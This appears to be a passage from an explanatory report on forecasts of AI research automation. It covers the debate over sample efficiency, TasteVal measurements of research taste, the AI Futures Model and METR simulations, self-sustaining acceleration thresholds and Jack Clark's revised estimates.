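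Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, told Patel in September that models might become extremely good at anything people turn into a benchmark while a gap persisted between their practice and the real world. He considered this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already produces some general improvement. Reed says he may be underestimating that improvement, but that companies have had more than a year to demonstrate it convincingly and haven't.

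### Whether automated research would fix sample efficiency

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion agree that models learn inefficiently but think the problem is temporary. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that data inefficiency will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI systems have fully automated AI research. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026), people who hold this view expect automated researchers to develop a learning method as efficient as a human's within months. Models would then learn new fields mainly from synthetic data, with a small amount of human data or real-world use to confirm that the method works.

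Researchers who learn inefficiently could still discover an efficient method, much as evolution produced human learning without understanding it, so this isn't circular. But it assumes that such a method exists and can run on chips. Human brains show only that some physical system can learn from little data. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, told Patel that his question is how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner a chip could run. If it is already close, even a million tireless researchers will find little left to improve.

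The search also needs a reliable test, and one already exists for training sample efficiency. Researchers can fix the amount of text and compare the losses, as NanoGPT Slowrun does. Models do well on problems that can be tested this way, but the contest's gains so far would still leave a very large gap in sample efficiency between models and people.

A new kind of learner could also face Copernicus's problem. Transformers have had nine years of tuning, and a replacement would probably lose to them at first. Suppose the part of the loss that more data can remove is *x*^−0.3 for the old method and 2*x*^−0.5 for the new one, where *x* is the amount of data relative to the smallest test. The new method's removable loss starts out twice as high but falls faster, and the two are equal when *x*^0.2 = 2, at 32 times the data. A researcher who looks only at the first score will drop the new method,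 but testing both with several amounts of data and comparing how quickly their losses fall would show that it is worth keeping. This bit of judgment can therefore be turned into a procedure, though only once the new method runs well enough to show a trend. Before then, somebody has to believe in it without much evidence, as Sutskever does with ideas he finds beautiful.

Learning over months is harder to test than learning from a fixed text. A model that works ten times as fast as a person could finish a three-month job in about nine days, but only if the customers and colleagues in the test are simulated too. Reed doubts that researchers in an isolated data centre could tell which of two continual learning methods is better without a varied set of real problems to try them on. This may be too pessimistic, since a method that works on games, software and simulated offices might also work elsewhere.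 The transformer is a precedent, though Reed could call it a lucky exception.

Even a perfectly sample-efficient model would need data to learn from. If a job has no records, better sample efficiency could at most let a model learn it quickly after starting work. People who expect rapid progress already allow for a little real-world use, so they and Reed disagree mainly about how much models would need.

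Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a broader doubt in the November debate with Kokotajlo. He considered a company with a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of human data. For an explosion to happen, AI systems would have to keep finding ways to use both more efficiently, by many orders of magnitude, before the improvements ran out. He thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident of that, and he gave an explosion a 10–20% chance of happening within three years. Better sample efficiency would stretch the data further and better taste would stretch the chips further, but neither guarantees that enough improvements remain to be found.

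### Where each side would have to give ground

Patel's side would have to admit that AI's mathematical successes came on problems people had already chosen and knew how to check. These successes are strong evidence that models can take over solving such problems in AI research, but weak evidence that models can set a laboratory's direction. If people continue to choose the goals and measures, research could become much faster without being fully automated. The claim that the sample efficiency problem will soon solve itself is a forecast, so it can't serve as evidence that the necessary discovery is near.

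The sceptics would have to admit that AI research may not need its equivalent of Galois. Much of the progress in the NanoGPT speedrun came from fairly ordinary ideas, and a company gains from a faster training run even if the idea behind it wasn't profound. Learning poorly from little data also matters little where experiments are cheap and the results are clear. If Reed's argument is correct, automated AI research would be limited in what it could do for other fields, but this wouldn't prevent a company from automating it.

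A company could narrow the disagreement with a fairly direct experiment. It would give an AI system and a group of its researchers the same compute and let each choose their own research directions for six months. Outsiders would then write new tests, including some for jobs that neither side had trained its models to do, and use them to compare the resulting models.

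## What the measurements do to forecasts

Before TasteVal, anyone forecasting the automation of AI research had to guess how fast AI systems' research taste would improve. In some models, that guess determines whether progress speeds up by itself or slows down as good ideas get harder to find.

### The AI Futures Model's results

The AI Futures Model gives a range of outcomes. Each of its builders chooses a range of plausible values for every uncertain quantity, and a computer runs the model thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges. In December 2025, 38% of simulations using Eli Lifland's ranges contained a taste-only singularity, in which better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last. In his median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

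The median case was fairly close to the point where doublings of research speed from taste alone stop taking longer each time. Taste grows as S^m, where S is software efficiency, so it doubles each time S rises by a factor of 2^(1/m). If β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last. This ratio equals the median case's 1.2 when β is about 1.26 times m, so taste would have had to grow only about 26% faster for the slowdown to disappear.

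In the typical simulation under Lifland's choices, superintelligence arrived five years after an automated coder, meaning AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff. Superintelligence here means AI that is twice as far ahead of the best people as they are of the median professional, in virtually all mental work. Lifland himself expected the gap to be about two years, mainly because the model leaves out automated work on chips and in the wider economy.

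In a mid-2026 update, Lifland raised two of his estimates after seeing preliminary results from TasteVal. Together the changes make taste grow about 16% faster, which is less than the 26% needed for a taste-only singularity. Daniel Kokotajlo didn't change his estimates because they were already higher. In his version, taste grows about 30% faster than in Lifland's new one. The team also began to count the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. All the forecasts now assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

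Taste matters most once coding is automated. In the update, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers about twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. At that rate, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which would put full automation in the spring of 2028.

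### Putting TasteVal's rate into the model

The AI Futures Model ties research taste to capability rather than to time, so Jaffe and Sherburn compared each AI system's compute multiplier with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before GPT-5.2 and has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8) since then. The AI Futures team estimates current progress at 15 points a year. At that rate, the multiplier doubles in just under four months.

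Under the parameters Kokotajlo was using on 16 August 2026, taste doubles about every 8 points. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the 8 with 4.6, kept his other parameters, and ran 10,000 simulations.

| Result | Taste doubles every 8 points or so | Taste doubles every 4.6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
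| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

The new median is late November 2028, well under a year after Kokotajlo's simple estimate for automated coding. With his original rate, the gap is about two years.

The change is so large because Kokotajlo's parameters were already balanced between acceleration and slowdown. A 51% chance of a singularity means 8 points per doubling is close to the break-even rate. The next table uses that break-even rate to estimate the effects of other rates. The third column covers 30 points, or two years at the current pace, and the last column applies the formula for doublings of research speed.

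| Source of the rate | Points per doubling of taste | Growth of taste over 30 points | Length of each doubling of research speed compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal before December 2025 | 15.7 | 4 times | 1.95 times |
| TasteVal since then, slow end of the interval | 8.8 | 11 times | 1.07 times |
| Kokotajlo's parameters | 8 | 13 times | The same |
| TasteVal since then, best estimate | 4.6 | 92 times | 0.74 times |
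| TasteVal since then, fast end of the interval | 3.1 | 820 times | 0.65 times |

At the slow end of TasteVal's interval, taste grows more slowly than Kokotajlo had assumed, so the measurement doesn't rule out his original figure. Anyone who used the rate from before December 2025 would have become much more sceptical of a taste-only singularity.

### The assumptions behind the new dates

Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, and state three assumptions:

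- Taste keeps doubling every 4.6 points for as long as the forecast runs.
- The parts of taste that TasteVal doesn't test, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.
- Kokotajlo's other parameters are right.

The assumption about the untested parts of taste is the weakest, because some evidence points against it. Opus 5 did about as well as the best experts on TasteVal but scored close to chance when predicting which research proposals experts would prefer. If problem selection counts as much as experimental taste and improves only at TasteVal's old rate of one doubling per 15.7 points, taste as a whole would double about every 7 points, which would remove most of the difference from Kokotajlo's figure.

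There is less evidence against the assumption that the rate will continue, but there isn't much evidence for it either. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that taste improves as fast in frontier research as it does on tasks that fit on one chip. That may be too optimistic if the largest training runs require kinds of judgment that small experiments don't develop.

TasteVal also measures taste in different units from the AI Futures Model. It measures how much compute a researcher saves, while the model defines taste as the value of the experiments a company chooses. If a compute multiplier of 2 halves the time a project takes, research goes twice as fast, and the multiplier can be treated as taste. If it is only equivalent to having twice as many chips, the model's default exponent of 0.65 makes research 1.57 times as fast. By that conversion too, taste would double only about every 7 points.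 Jaffe and Sherburn's multiplier measures time on a single chip, which favors the first conversion, but the right conversion for a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments at once is probably somewhere between the two.

### When progress would sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask a related question without a detailed simulation. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can keep up without any growth in human labor or training compute. This is possible only if a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%.

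They note that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, and conclude that, over time, 1% more effort produces about 1% more efficiency. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to an AI system's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by at least 1%, so a whole point has to raise it by at least about 15% (1/6.5, or 0.154). Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

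The real effect seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a rise in log productivity of ln(4)/16, or about 0.09, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, in which case the rise per point would be even smaller.

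But an average over 16 points of capability can hide a recent rise, and they believe the effect has been growing. To pass the threshold, research effort would have to double at least every 4.5 points. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about 12 times. That would be just enough if capability had risen by 16 points since early 2025, but the company's newest models have probably improved by more than that. METR also regards such estimates as very weak evidence.

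The threshold is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, for all of AI development rather than pretraining alone, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, the threshold drops to about 0.07, and even the 0.09 would exceed it. The threshold could also be higher, because AI systems now do a fast-growing share of research work. If total effort is growing much more than threefold a year and algorithms aren't improving any faster, each unit of effort is achieving less, and the threshold is above 0.154. Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR. They consider the effect of more capable models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

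### What taste adds to the calculation

Cunningham and colleagues left research taste for future work. In their equations, a more capable AI system helps because AI researchers running on the same amount of computing power get more research done. The exponent γ sets the size of this effect. When γ is 0.2, each additional ECI point increases the work done by about 22%. They get their range for γ, 0.15 to 0.3, by dividing the results of two studies that covered different tasks and generations of models.

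Jaffe and Sherburn add an effect through taste. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiments about 15% more productive (ln 2/4.6 = 0.151). Progress then sustains itself if

γK + 0.151E > 0.154

where K is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers and E is the share that goes on experiments AI systems direct. Spending on people adds nothing to the left-hand side, because people don't get better when the AI system does. The table shows how large γ has to be for several ways of dividing the money.

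| People | Experiments (E) | AI researchers (K) | γ needed without taste | γ needed with taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.54 | 0.18 |
| 33% | 20% | 47% | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 33% | 40% | 27% | 0.58 | 0.35 |

Without taste, none of these laboratories passes for any γ in the range. With taste, a γ of 0.21 is enough for a fully automated laboratory to pass unless experiments take more than about 95% of the budget, and most of the range is above 0.21.

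If a third of spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only when γ is in the upper half of its range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The left-hand side is an average of γ, 0.151 and, for people, zero. The 0.151 is already slightly below the threshold, and giving a third of the weight to zero lowers the average much further.

A third is a realistic share, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Jaffe and Sherburn's more dramatic result therefore describes a company that has already automated its research, so it can't be evidence that a company will do so. Jaffe and Sherburn also have to assume that the existing estimate of γ doesn't include any taste. Otherwise, they have counted part of the effect twice.

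### A forecast without a taste term

The model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and none of them represents research taste. In its median case, AI research is still 99% automated in late 2032. In most simulations, research output by 2035 is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level.

The share of research tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 73% of tasks takes a 4.5- to 67-fold increase in effective compute. At the start of 2026, effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year, with software improving fivefold and compute growing 2.6-fold. If both rates held steady and the other values were in the middle of their ranges, automation would rise from its 2026 level to 99% in five to six years. The forecast therefore mostly extends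 existing trends and doesn't depend on an accelerating feedback loop.

METR deliberately made several cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates quite everything and can't make up for tasks it is unable to do by doing more of the others. The forecast date for 99% automation depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how much extra capability it takes to automate more tasks. Both would have to be unfavorable to push that date past 2036. The parameter values are educated guesses, though, and nobody can test the model on earlier years because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

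The forecast of 99% automation of AI research requires AI to have some taste, but not superhuman taste. Choosing experiments is one of the tasks on the S-shaped curve, and the model assumes that AI gets better at it along with everything else. The forecast's date isn't directly comparable with Jaffe and Sherburn's 2028.9, which is for superintelligence. If the simpler model is roughly right, the growth of taste matters less for whether companies automate most AI research by the mid-2030s than for how fast AI improves afterwards.

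### Jack Clark's change of estimate

In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic used his judgment rather than a forecasting model to estimate when an AI system could train its own successor without human help. He put the chance at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% for 2027. He thought AI could already do much, perhaps all, of the engineering. On an Anthropic test in which a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, the average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

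He didn't expect full automation in 2027 because he thought AI research requires some creativity, which AI systems hadn't yet shown in a major way. One of his examples was a project in which mathematicians had a Gemini model try to solve about 700 open problems. The model produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians found only one of them interesting. But he argued that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, so uncreative systems could still improve themselves, though more slowly.

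NDTV reported that by October Clark thought 2027 was more likely than 2028, and that he gave TasteVal and recent mathematical results as reasons. The change may be smaller than it sounds. If his 30% estimate in May covered the period through the end of 2027, it left about 30% for 2028 alone, so a shift of even a few percentage points would have put 2027 ahead. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that the systems in TasteVal didn't have to choose a problem, train a new AI model or decide how to change themselves, all of which a full cycle of self-improvement would require.

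Since TasteVal's best submissions mostly combined published methods, they mainly support his argument that uncreative systems could still improve themselves.

### How far ten months of data can reach

TasteVal's faster trend began in December 2025 and had lasted about ten months when Jaffe and Sherburn published it. It would have to continue for about two more years to reach their median date for superintelligence. At one doubling every three months, efficiency would rise another 256-fold in that time. The interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 months, which would give a rise of about 18,000-fold, to 5.0 months, which would give about 28-fold.

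The AI Futures team's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted. By that rule, this trend would probably continue until about late summer 2027.

The compute multiplier may also run into a limit on TasteVal's tasks. Opus 5.5 runs about 24 experiments in 40 hours, or one every 100 minutes. A system that matched the expert's final score with its first experiment would have a multiplier of about 24, unless it also shortened the experiment. Opus 5.5's multiplier is 2.3, less than four doublings below that limit. Jaffe and Sherburn could still compare new systems with older ones, but a multiplier of 500 would no longer mean that a system had done the expert's 40 hours of work in five minutes.

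Their other measure, models' final scores, gives a much slower forecast. Final scores doubled every 14.6 months, or about every 18 ECI points at the current pace. The final score arguably matches the AI Futures Model's definition of taste better, in which case taste would be growing less than half as fast as Kokotajlo assumed. This argument isn't decisive, because final scores rise slowly once a problem is nearly solved, however good the researcher is.

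None of these models has a separate term for sample efficiency. In the AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model, a method that lets AI learn from less data counts only as part of software efficiency, like any other saving in training compute. Cunningham and colleagues include data as a possible bottleneck in one version of their model, but not in the calculation of the 0.154 threshold.

Lifland thinks that modelling data explicitly would probably move the forecast dates a bit later, especially if synthetic data is a poor substitute for real data. In December, Kokotajlo named data efficiency and continual learning as the two limitations of current AI that seemed most plausible to him. He thought that learning from a fleet of deployed agents might make up for poor data efficiency, and that very large stores of files, regular weight updates and quickly built practice environments might make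 up for the lack of continual learning. He also found it plausible that AI would reach human level in both within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks could discover a highly sample-efficient learning method, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Their equations can't be used to estimate how likely that is.
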